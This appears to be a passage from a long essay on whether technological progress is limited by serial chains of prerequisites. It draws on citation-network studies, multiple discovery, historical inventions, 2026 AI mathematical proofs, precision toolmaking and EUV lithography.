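Citations chosen by popularity do little to lengthen the chain, because the most cited papers in the model are generally the oldest, and a link to a very old paper skips most of the history in between.

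Neither rule describes invention well. A phone contains ancient screws as well as a chip that may be a year old. But a technology's depth depends only on its deepest predecessor, so the phone is one link deeper than the chip, however old the screws are. Chains grow in proportion to the number of technologies if each new technology has one recent prerequisite. The first rule needs a much stronger assumption, that even the newest thing an inventor needs is often quite old. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that real authors prefer to cite recent papers, a preference their model leaves out.

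Chain length also depends on how long something counts as recent. If inventors build on the latest tenth of everything known, instead of the latest 100 items, the range they choose from widens as knowledge grows, and the chains again grow logarithmically. But a hundredfold increase in the number of technologies adds about 90 links, compared with five under the first rule.

Depth can also grow at a rate between these two extremes. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, scattered points at random in a square and linked each to nearby points further along in both directions, about 22 on average. With about 5,000 points, the longest chain from one corner to the opposite one averaged 136 links. With 50,000, it averaged 438, or 3.2 times as many, which is close to the square root of ten. If the points stay equally far apart, ten times as many fill a square 3.2 times as long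 and wide, and the chain grows only in proportion to the square's length. This might be a fair picture of a technology that branches into new specialities as it advances, in which case a hundredfold increase would make the chains ten times as long.

### What citations show

Choosing between these rules requires a large set of real inventions with recorded links, and citations are the only such records available in the millions. Patents and papers each cite earlier documents of their own kind. Since a document can normally cite only what already exists, the resulting graph has almost no loops.

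Published distances in such networks are often the shortest ones. Of 4.8 million US patents, for example, 61% lead back through citations to a research article, and patents and papers connected this way are typically two to four links from the other domain. This shows that much invention stays close to science, but shortest distances reveal little about depth, because a project has to wait for its longest chain. In Price and Evans's network of 50,000 points, the shortest route between the corners had 64 links and the longest had 438. They note that finding the longest route, with a weight on each link, is the same calculation as finding the critical path in Kelley and Walker's scheduling method.

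They also found that many chains tied for the longest or came close. This would make the depth of such a network hard to reduce, just as the five-step project became harder to shorten once two of its chains tied.

*How Cumulative is Technological Knowledge?* (Persoon, Bekkers and Alkemade, 2020) measured chains of citations in patents filed before 2009. It counted only citations between patents in the same technology, so a wind-turbine chain contains only wind-turbine patents. In the four technologies it studied most closely, the chains grew roughly in proportion to the number of patents.

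| Technology | US patents | Links added to the average chain per 1,000 patents | Links added to the longest chain per 1,000 patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 3,608 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Photovoltaics | 9,088 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Wind turbines | 5,405 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Diesel-type engines | 6,466 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

If depth grew with the logarithm of the number of patents, going from 1,000 patents to 2,000 would lengthen the chains as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000. In these data, the second increase adds about four times as much as the first. But the longest chain gains only one link for every 110 to 480 patents, compared with one for every 50 under the rule of the latest 100. Multiplying these rates by the numbers of patents gives longest chains of about 14 links for diesel-type engines and 48 for wind turbines. Patents rarely cited one another before 1940, so these chains formed mostly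 after that, gaining a link every one and a half to five years.

Persoon and colleagues attribute the straight line to a rise in citations: in all four technologies, later patents cited more of their own field than earlier ones had. A patent that cites more predecessors is more likely to cite at least one that is recent and already at the end of a long chain. If each patent cited a fixed number of predecessors, the usual models would predict chains that grow logarithmically or not at all. The researchers suggest that as a field develops, it becomes harder to invent anything in it without using earlier discoveries.

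That explanation also suggests that the line will bend as a field grows. In photovoltaics, the number of citations each new patent made to others in the field rose by about one for every 2,000 patents. At that rate, each new patent in a field of 600,000 would need about 300 such citations, but patents in the broad fields of about that size in the same study average a few dozen at most. So the data favour proportional growth for a technology with a few thousand inventions, but give little support for extending it to hundreds of thousands.

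A citation is also weak evidence that one technology needed another. Patent examiners add some of the citations. By both of Persoon and colleagues' measures, US patents appear three to four times as dependent on their own field as European patents, although most of the European patents have a US counterpart for the same invention. Because the inventions are mostly the same, most of that difference must come from the American habit of citing more. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70% of the works in a typical paper's bibliography. Patent data also miss dependencies on advances that nobody patented, and chains confined to one field miss dependencies that run through another. For example, a wind turbine may depend on advances in magnets or carbon fibre that appear nowhere in its chain.

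Comparisons between fields are more reliable than the chain lengths, because the same citing habits apply to every field. Nuclear technology needed about a fifteenth as many patents as packing and transport to reach the same number of within-field citations. In the American data, physics, electricity and chemistry generally build on themselves more than textiles or household goods do. If these differences reflect real dependencies, extra researchers should shorten the development of a new package more than that of a new reactor.

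How much millions of researchers could achieve depends most on whether chains lengthen with each invention or with each year. If inventors need about a year to learn of a new device and build on it, and a field produces 100 inventions a year, each new invention builds on one about 100 places back. If the field expands tenfold, the same delay covers 1,000 places, and the chains still gain one link a year. Persoon and colleagues found a similar pattern across 24 technologies. In fields with more patents per year, each additional patent did less to raise the number of citations to the field, which rises and falls with chain length. In the European data, the relationship was close to one in which this number grows by the same amount each year in fast and slow fields.

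Part of this result may be an artefact. Patents in every field cite a limited number of predecessors, so a field with ten times as many patents will almost automatically show a smaller increase per patent. But the same pattern appears over time within single technologies. Chains of nuclear and engine patents lengthened faster per patent when patenting slowed towards 2009, while chains of wind-turbine patents lengthened more slowly when patenting surged. Persoon and colleagues suggest that when many people work on a technology, they divide into specialities and no longer need to master all of it. It could also be that fields requiring little prior knowledge attract more inventors. If the first explanation is right, a larger population of researchers would put much of its work into new branches, and the longest chains would grow at a rate set mainly by how quickly one researcher can build on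 another's result.

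## Were past inventions made as soon as their prerequisites existed?

If missing prerequisites set the pace of invention, a new device should appear soon after its last prerequisite does. Several people should often invent it at about the same time, because that prerequisite becomes available to all of them together. If something else set the pace, there should be long gaps between when an invention became possible and when someone made it. More researchers can close a gap that exists because too few people were trying, but they can't build a device from prerequisites that don't exist yet.

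Aluminium fits the first pattern. By 1854 chemists could extract the metal with electric current, but their batteries made the process far too expensive. Dynamos made large currents cheap over the following decades, and in 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, puts the two discoveries about a month apart and gives a similar interval for the liquefaction of oxygen.

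### Inventions made more than once

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched biographies, letters and notebooks for inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Most of the repeats came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) includes later cases, such as the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s.

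In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 "multiples", discoveries made independently more than once. About a fifth of the repeats came within a year of the first discovery, and about a third came at least ten years after it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton named two conditions that make a discovery virtually inevitable: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition has nothing to do with prerequisites, and a list of multiples contains only discoveries that met both conditions.

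The historian Derek de Solla Price, whose citation model appeared in the previous section, showed that such a list proves little. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. The number of people who reach for a given apple then follows the Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so the share of apples that k people reach for is 1/(e × k!).

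| Independent discoverers | Cases in Merton's list | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close except in the last row. All the apples were ripe, but 368 were not picked. Multiples are evidence that the prerequisites of those discoveries existed, but chance alone would produce about as many multiples even if more than a third of possible discoveries were not made.

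Lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they cannot show how common duplication is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that started from whole populations of researchers, papers or patents.

| Evidence | What counted as duplication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else published the result first | about 2.5% of projects |
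| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams solved closely related proteins at once | 2.9% of proteins |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced the same lasting technical term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patents, applications from about 1996 to 2012 | The patent office had to decide who invented first | 0.02% of patents |

The first figure is inferred from a survey in which 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. The article doubles this because the average project was presumably half finished. The third figure is probably too high, since one author may have used a new term in two papers. The patent figure depends on rivals filing for patents at nearly the same time.

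If someone else has a 2.5% chance each year of making a given discovery, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is 0.975^20, or 60%. An ordinary result would therefore probably still be missing 20 years later if its discoverer had abandoned it. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of related proteins in the data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and proteins that several teams solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. New Things Under the Sun suggests that the yearly chance might be 10% for an important idea, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds it in 20 years.

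More researchers would shorten these waits. If a discovery has a steady 2.5% chance of being made each year, the average wait is 40 years. Ten times as many researchers, spread over the same problems in the same proportions, would cut it to about four. None of this time is serial in the sense used in the earlier sections, because the discovery was possible throughout.

### Were they the same invention, and were they independent?

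Whether an invention came late depends on how it is defined. Ogburn and Thomas recorded five claimants to the steamboat. One of them, the Marquis de Jouffroy, drove a boat up the Saône by steam in 1783, while Robert Fulton began a profitable service on the Hudson in 1807. If a steamboat is any boat that steam can move, the prerequisites existed by 1783 and Fulton was late, but if it must also run at a profit, Jouffroy had not invented it. The same problem arises with the light bulb. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history of Thomas Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Most early bulbs burned out quickly, partly because too much air remained inside. Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865 could remove much more of it, and Edison and Joseph Swan both had practical lamps by about 1880. A loose definition therefore adds inventors and lengthens the delay,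 while a strict one leaves a few rivals who followed the last component by about 15 years.

Even in science, where journals often publish matching discoveries side by side, some matches are closer than others. Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, told INSEAD Knowledge that this was true of the 10,927 pairs of papers he had found that others habitually cite together.

Ideas may also have leaked between rivals, which would make discoveries look more independent than they were. Wars allow a rough test. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that scientists gave to the other side's papers fell by 85%. According to New Things Under the Sun, the subjects of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended, whereas both sides should have kept making the same discoveries if existing knowledge determined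 what came next. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. Persi Diaconis, at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had worked extensively on such problems.

This suggests that inventors on both sides had many possible next steps and took different ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the war also gave each side different problems to solve, and each soon lacked the other's recent results, so they no longer had the same prerequisites.

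### The hourglass and the bicycle

Some inventions seem to have arrived long after their prerequisites existed. Fortier-Dubois, who built the historical tech tree, writes in Asterisk that the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then, glassblowing was about 1,300 years old, and water clocks were much older.

A missing material probably does not explain why the hourglass was not invented sooner. An hourglass needs dry grains of even size that will not clog the neck or wear it away. One medieval recipe used marble dust, boiled in wine and dried, and Roman craftsmen had marble and wine. They could also blow two glass bulbs and join them with wax and cord.

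Demand is a better explanation. By the 14th century, Mediterranean sailors were navigating by compass and chart, and they needed to know how long they had held a course to work out how far they had travelled. A water clock is of little use on a rolling deck. An English royal ship bought a dozen or more sandglasses in the 1340s, within a few years of the painting. As mechanical clocks spread, people were also starting to count hours of equal length, which suits a device that always measures the same interval. Still, courts in Athens and Rome had timed speeches with water clocks, so the ancient world had some use for a timer. Demand may explain why hourglasses became common when they did, but it does not explain why none are known from the 1,300 years when they were already possible. Some may have been made and lost, but on present evidence nobody made one in that time.

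The modern "safety" bicycle dates from 1885 and had to wait for the right kind of chain. On a penny-farthing the pedals turn the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals carries the rider forward by one wheel circumference. A wheel 1.5 metres across gives 4.7 metres per turn, which is why the wheel was so large and riders had so far to fall. A chain that turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals gives the same distance with a wheel half the size. The chain has to be light, strong and accurately made, and Hans Renold patented a suitable one in 1880. The finished design followed this last important component by five years, which is close to what the first pattern predicts. Poor roads did not delay it, since it came three years before John Dunlop's air-filled tyre made rough surfaces bearable, though the tyre did help it spread.

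The first two-wheeler is harder to explain. Karl von Drais's running machine of 1817 was a wooden beam with two wheels in line, the front one steerable, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A wheelwright could have built it centuries earlier. Bad roads would have made it unpleasant to ride, but towns and estates had some smooth paths. Failed harvests in 1816 had made horses expensive to feed, which may have given Drais's contemporaries an unusual reason to want one, though historians dispute whether this influenced him. People did lack the knowledge that a rider can balance on two wheels in line, but they could have learned this at any time by building the machine.

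That knowledge did not lead quickly to the next step either. Riders of Drais's machine could coast downhill with both feet off the ground, and craftsmen had used cranks for centuries, yet pedals on the front wheel did not become popular until the 1860s. The history of the bicycle therefore includes two delays when no component was missing, one of centuries and one of more than 40 years, and then a delay of five years after a component arrived. New Things Under the Sun argues that ideas are easiest to miss when their importance is clear only afterwards. Drais's machine, which looked like a toy, is a good example.

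### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Conclusions drawn from single cases depend heavily on who picks the cases. In the 1960s two American agencies, both with a stake in the results, paid for larger studies that traced finished innovations back to the research they had used.

Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised in *Science* in 1967, was the Department of Defense's attempt to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers analysed 20 weapon systems, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. They identified 710 "events", meaning pieces of work that had produced significant new knowledge or shown that a new engineering idea would work. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3%, about two events, as science that nobody had directed towards a practical need. Large improvements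 over earlier weapons usually came from many modest advances combined.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES, traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. Of roughly 340 key events, about 70% were research without a practical mission, 20% were research with one, and 10% were development.

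| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 20 weapon systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Events | 710 | about 340 |
| How far back | mostly to 1945, about 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Research with no practical aim | 0.3% | about 70% |

The two results disagree less than they seem to. In TRACES, undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. A study that covers only the preceding 20 years misses most of it. The choice of cases also affects the result, because a better torpedo draws mainly on engineering, while an electron microscope depends on the discovery that electrons behave like waves.

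Neither percentage measures how much of the critical path was basic research. Suppose two of Hindsight's 710 events were discoveries that all the others relied on. They would be 0.3% of the events, but every chain would include them.

TRACES found that an innovation took nine years on average from conception to demonstration. This average measures how long this final stage took with the staffing of the time, not the minimum time it required. The longer lags, from a discovery to its use, include at least three things: work that had to follow the discovery, waiting for other prerequisites, and time when nobody saw the connection. If an invention needs one result that is 30 years old and another that is ten years old, the average lag is 20 years, but the invention has been possible for at most ten.

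Both studies also worked backwards from successful innovations. This method always finds precursors, such as Colt's revolver for the film camera, but it misses inventions that could have been made but weren't, such as an hourglass in the year 500. Neither team asked, for each earlier event, whether the innovation could have happened without it. Their evidence shows that real innovations drew on decades of earlier work in several fields, but not how many of those decades were necessary.

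### Two refutations of one hypothesis

Historians usually have to guess when a prerequisite arrived and who knew of it. The dates are much better known for two results from October 2026. Both concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that there is a constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

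On 26 October OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation hours later. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's method grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Both companies checked their proofs with the language Lean.

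The discoveries were even closer together than the announcements. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI dates its proof to 16 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives the same date for its core algorithm, which an internal Claude model found without human input in 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę* calls the two proofs almost identical and quotes Impagliazzo as saying he was completely shocked that they came on the same day.

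Some shared prerequisite had presumably just become available, and it could have been mathematical. Anthropic's 92 references include papers from 2024 and 2026 on tensors, which are many-dimensional arrays of numbers. If the algorithm needs a theorem from 2026, people had only months to find the algorithm. But citing a paper is weak evidence of needing it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simplified proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a still simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. This suggests that some of the original mathematics was unnecessary and that people might have found the result years earlier. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a simple proof is much easier to find once people know that a proof exists.

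The hypothesis had also received attention. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that relied on it, though researchers who build on an assumption have little reason to attack it. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

The new prerequisite was more likely a sufficiently capable AI model, which both companies had by that autumn. An earlier case supports this. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the "unit distance" conjecture in geometry, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for 80 years, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Anthropic employees then found that their Mythos model could also solve it, and The Decoder reports that Mythos often used a different approach. They knew that a solution existed, so this was not an independent discovery,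 but it suggests that more than one model was now able to solve the problem. In November the companies again published on the same day, this time proving that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, a question dating from 1979. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic was about six hours ahead and that the approaches partly differed.

Anthropic describes the work on the 3-SAT results as independent and concurrent, so neither model had the other's proof. But both models were trained on much the same mathematical literature, using broadly similar methods, which made their results less independent than those of Hall and Héroult. Rumours can also influence which problems a group chooses. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI began its work on the Millennium Prize problems, which led to its Navier–Stokes result, after hearing rumours that others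 had solved two of them.

The exact match in dates may be partly luck. If each company was equally likely to find the proof on any day of the same two months, both would find it on the same day about one time in 60. Both companies were attempting many famous problems (OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October alone), so an occasional match is unsurprising.

If the mathematics was ready years earlier, the 3-SAT case resembles the hourglass more than aluminium, because the missing piece was a capable enough solver. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can keep people away from a problem, and he expects AI to find easy solutions to more problems that people thought were hard. With such a backlog, AI could make many discoveries quickly without shortening any chain of dependent steps. The pace of discovery would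 be evidence about those chains only once most new proofs relied on results just a few weeks old.

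## How do better tools get made, and how many generations does it take?

An engineer who has designed a more accurate lathe has to make its parts with tools that already exist. Once the new lathe is running, she can use it to make the parts of a better one. A tool generation is one such cycle, in which people use existing tools to make a better set. The generations have to follow one another, because people must build each set of tools before they can use it to make the next. This makes tool generations the strongest candidate for a chain of steps that extra researchers cannot shorten.

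### Counting generations

If each generation improves accuracy by a factor f, then g generations improve it by f^g. Solving for g gives

generations needed = ln(total improvement) / ln(improvement per generation).

Suppose that manufacturers who can work to 10 micrometres, about a seventh of the width of a hair, want to work to 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. They need a 100,000-fold improvement. If each generation of tools improves precision by a factor of 3, the formula gives 10.5, so they need 11 generations. How long this takes depends on the cycle time, which is the time needed to design, make and test the new tools and build any factory they require.

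| Improvement per generation | Generations | Total time at five years each | Total time at six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 55 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 5 | 25 years | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3 | 15 years | 1.5 years |

A large population of researchers could try many designs in each generation and keep the best, which might increase the improvement per generation. But the number of generations needed depends on the logarithm of that improvement, which weakens the effect. Raising the improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 saves six generations, while raising it from 10 to 100 saves only two more. By contrast, making each generation ten times faster shortens the whole programme by the same factor.

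Aiming for a bigger improvement may also make each generation take longer. If the time per generation is proportional to the improvement factor f, the total time is proportional to f / ln f, which is smallest when f is about 2.7, so modest steps are fastest. If a hundredfold improvement takes only slightly longer than a threefold one, the large step is much better. Which of these is true depends on how people make tools better than the ones they started with.

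### How a tool can make something more accurate than itself

If every tool passed on its errors and added new ones, each generation would be less accurate than the last. Toolmakers avoid this by getting accuracy from something other than the tool that does the cutting.

Flat surfaces are the simplest example. The cutter of a machine tool slides along a guide, and any curve in the guide appears in the work. Early makers filed and rubbed two iron plates together until they fitted. But two plates can fit perfectly when one is a shallow dome and the other a matching bowl, as Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains. The solution is to make three. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the three plates, counting a hollow as negative. Two plates fit if their bulges cancel, so if every pair fits,

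a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0.

The first two equations imply that b equals c, and the third then implies that both are zero. In practice, a worker puts pigment on one plate, presses another against it, scrapes away the high spots that the pigment marks, and repeats this with each pair. The method requires neither a flat plate to start with nor an accurate scraper.

The algebra leaves out twisted plates, which have two opposite corners high and the other two low. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* shows how this shape can survive the procedure: three plates with the same twist all fit one another. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the error, because its high corners then meet the high corners of the plate it is tested against. *The testing of plane surfaces* notes that once three plates are flat, any of them can serve as the pattern for many more.

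Joseph Whitworth, who exhibited a surface plate in Glasgow in 1840, is usually credited with this method. But Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916) quotes James Nasmyth, a former employee of the London engineer, as saying that Maudslay's men already made plates in threes. According to the Linda Hall Library, Maudslay's surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, or 25 micrometres, and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter. Whitworth thus achieved two of the five tenfold improvements in the example above by refining a hand method. The work was still serial, because a worker has to see where two plates touch before knowing what to scrape next. More workers could have made more sets of plates, but they could not have done all the scrapings of one set at once.

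Accurate screws were harder to make. In a screw-cutting lathe, a master screw called the lead screw moves the cutter along the workpiece as it turns, so errors in the lead screw reappear in the new thread. Maudslay made his first lead screws without a master by pressing a slanted knife against a revolving cylinder of wood or soft metal. The slant drew the knife along in a spiral. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best in his first screw-cutting lathe, built around 1797. According to Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay*, the soft screws served as temporary masters for cutting permanent ones in steel.

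Making more screws and choosing the best one improves accuracy, but not by much. Suppose a screw can be wrong at ten places, and each error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a certain range. The chance that all ten fall in the middle third of that range is 1 in 3^10. A maker would therefore need about 59,000 screws to expect one that is three times as accurate throughout, and an instrument good enough to identify it.

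Correcting a known error is far more efficient. Chest of Books' *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* describes a lead screw that was a sixteenth of an inch too long in seven feet. A sloping bar and lever on the lathe gradually drew the cutter back by the same amount, so the lathe could use the faulty screw to cut one of the right length.

A long nut reduces the effect of irregular errors in a screw by averaging them. Maudslay cut one screw with 50 threads to the inch and fitted it with a nut a foot long, which gripped 600 threads at once. If the threads' errors were independent, the nut's position would be about 24 times (roughly the square root of 600) as accurate as a single thread. Neighbouring threads tend to share errors, so the real gain would have been smaller. A maker can also use such a nut to improve the screw. The ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica explained that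 a long, tight nut cannot move freely along an uneven screw, so grinding paste between the two wears the unevenness away.

Workers can separate a measuring instrument's errors from those of the object it measures. Suppose an engineer checks a straightedge by sliding a gauge along a rail, and at one point the gauge reads 5 micrometres. She turns the straightedge over and faces the gauge the other way, so that the rail's error counts in the opposite direction, and the gauge reads 1 micrometre at the same point. Half the sum of the readings, 3 micrometres, is the straightedge's error, and half the difference, 2 micrometres, is the rail's. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys methods like this one that need no outside standard.

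Better measurement can remove the need for a better part. The physicist Albert Michelson built a machine for ruling thousands of evenly spaced grooves, and tried to correct its screw by measuring the errors and shaping two cams to cancel them. According to Physics Today, this kind of correction is limited because some errors soon change. Newport's *Ruled Diffraction Gratings* describes a later machine that uses light waves to measure its position and corrects that position for every groove, which has the same effect as a perfect screw. Its builders needed automatic control and sensitive light detectors instead of further generations of better screws, but those technologies had long chains of development of their own.

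### Two centuries of machining

Maudslay took only about three years to replace his lathe of 1797 with one that had a cast-iron bed and 28 interchangeable gears, so that a single lead screw could cut many different threads. The preceding centuries are harder to divide into generations. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* (Battison, 1966) identifies a lead screw and an adjustable cutter in a drawing of a lathe from 1483. That lathe was probably for wood, and Battison attributes the rapid development around 1800 to growing industrial demand. As with the hourglass, all the necessary parts may therefore have been available for much of the interval before Maudslay.

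In 1983 the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi published a chart showing how machining accuracy had improved over the 20th century, with separate curves for normal, precision and ultraprecision work. Extended to 2020, the curves reach about 200, 5 and 0.3 nanometres, respectively.

Going from Maudslay's 25 micrometres to 0.3 nanometres is an improvement by a factor of about 85,000, close to the 100,000 in the table. Over 220 years, this could be about ten generations of roughly 20 years, each with a threefold improvement, or five generations of roughly 45 years, each with a tenfold improvement. Taniguchi's curves fit either history because they show what manufacturers achieved but not which machines they needed.

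The improvement was also very uneven. Whitworth's plates were flat to about 250 nanometres in the mid-19th century, which is close to the chart's figure for *normal* machining in 2020. A craftsman could make one simple shape that accurately more than a century before factories could routinely cut all sorts of shapes to a similar accuracy. Counting generations by the best accuracy achieved leaves out those needed to achieve it quickly, cheaply and reliably.

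### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chip lithography shows the same pattern in much more detail. A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive material called resist. The optics usually shrink the image fourfold, so an error on the mask is only a quarter as large on the chip. The width of the finest lines is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

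where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus, and k depends on the rest of the process.

Between 1982 and 2001, manufacturers shortened the wavelength from 436 to 193 nanometres in three steps, each by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. They tried a fourth step, to 157 nanometres, but abandoned it. In 2019 they started volume production with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenfold reduction. Resolution improved only about 3.5-fold, because the numerical aperture fell from 1.35 in the best 193-nanometre machines to 0.33 in the first EUV production machines. According to Yen's *EUV lithography*, machines with an aperture of 0.55 became available in 2024. These improve resolution by a further factor of 1.7.

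EUV lithography machines need mirrors instead of lenses because all materials absorb EUV light. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita had no suitable mirrors until Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee made some by stacking many thin layers (Hecht, 2023, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). The first EUV images, which Kinoshita showed in 1986, had a resolution of 4 micrometres, and by 1990 researchers at AT&T had reached 50 nanometres (Naulleau, 2019, *EUV Lithography*). Resolution improved 80-fold in those four years, but volume production, with lines about 20 nanometres wide, took another 29 years.

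Much of that time was spent making the machines faster. The first prototype, in 2006, needed more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, while machines about a decade later could expose 125 an hour (*Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* gives both figures). That is a 2,600-fold increase in speed, which the formula converts to 3.4 generations at a factor of 10 per generation. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) dates the prototypes of the Dutch manufacturer ASML to 2006, its pre-production model to 2010 and its first production model to 2013. These intervals of four and three years are somewhat shorter than the five-year cycle assumed in the table.

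Engineers could work on most parts of the machine at the same time, but each part also had to wait for something.

| Part | What allowed an early start | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Visible light could measure much of their shape | Multilayer coatings and instruments able to measure errors below 0.1 nanometres |
| Masks | Visible light could reveal larger defects | EUV inspection for defects that visible light misses |
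| Resist | Particle accelerators called synchrotrons supplied EUV light | Access to machines that project fine patterns |
| Light source | Engineers could test it without the rest of the machine | More powerful and reliable lasers |
| Factory processes | Small test exposures | Full-size machines |

*EUV lithography* (Kemp and Wurm, 2006) describes several of these waits. Resist makers had little access to exposure machines until four small ones became available in about 2004 to 2006. Mirrors had to match their intended shape to within about 0.08 nanometres on average, less than the width of an atom, so progress depended on better ways of measuring them. ASML's Erik Loopstra told Hecht, "Everything you can measure, you can manufacture." Masks were also hard to inspect. Visible light did not reveal a defect only 25 nanometres across, buried under the reflecting layers, that changed the width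 of a printed line by 20%.

Some parts could compensate for others. If each wafer needs T seconds for handling and alignment, and its resist needs an energy E at a power P, a machine exposes

3,600 / (T + E/P)

wafers an hour. In Kemp and Wurm's example, a 115-watt source exposes a sensitive resist in 9 seconds. Adding 27 seconds for handling gives 100 wafers an hour. With a resist half as sensitive, exposure takes 18 seconds and the output falls to 80. Engineers could restore it by doubling the source power to 230 watts or by cutting the handling time to 18 seconds. A dependency graph in which a step waits for *all* its predecessors does not capture this kind of choice. When any of several solutions will do, the project waits only for the first to succeed, so it helps to have separate teams pursue all of them.

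Most of the improvement had to come from the light source. In 2015 Semiconductor Digest's *EUVL Focus* reported that more sensitive resists were not ready and might not be for many years. In 2006 the strongest sources, which passed an electrical discharge through tin, had reached about 80 watts in bursts, but heat was hindering further progress. Developers turned to firing lasers at droplets of tin, and in 2013 the American company Cymer reported exceeding 10 watts with this method. ASML bought Cymer, and Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports that a way to reach 250 watts, enough for volume production, was first demonstrated in 2014.

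Working on several approaches in parallel helped keep the laser-driven tin source available as an option. Hecht reports that researchers in the American programme began with six approaches and compared them every six months. The tin source ranked last at the start but eventually became the first choice. If the programme had tried the six one at a time, in order of promise, it would have reached the tin source last.

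The 33 years between the first image and volume production were not all serial either. Kinoshita's first audience doubted the idea, and he continued with a group of about five others. Large-scale industrial funding began only in 1997, when Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium. The consortium planned a three-year programme and extended it to six years (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008, *EUV LLC*). More money in 1986 might have saved several years, though probably not the years that chipmakers spent learning to use full-size machines. Jos Benschop, who led ASML's programme, had once predicted volume production in 2006, which was 13 years too early. Kelley and Walker warned about this kind of error in projects that must wait for the slowest of several uncertain parts.

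Chips also help to make their successors. Engineers use computers built from current chips to run design software, work out how to adjust mask patterns so that they print correctly, and control the lithography machines. This dependency is weaker than resist's dependency on an exposure machine, because if computers were half as fast, engineers could wait twice as long for a calculation or, in many cases, divide it among twice as many computers. A better printing tool can also reduce the need for computing. Kemp and Wurm expected EUV masks to need much less adjustment than the masks for 193-nanometre light.

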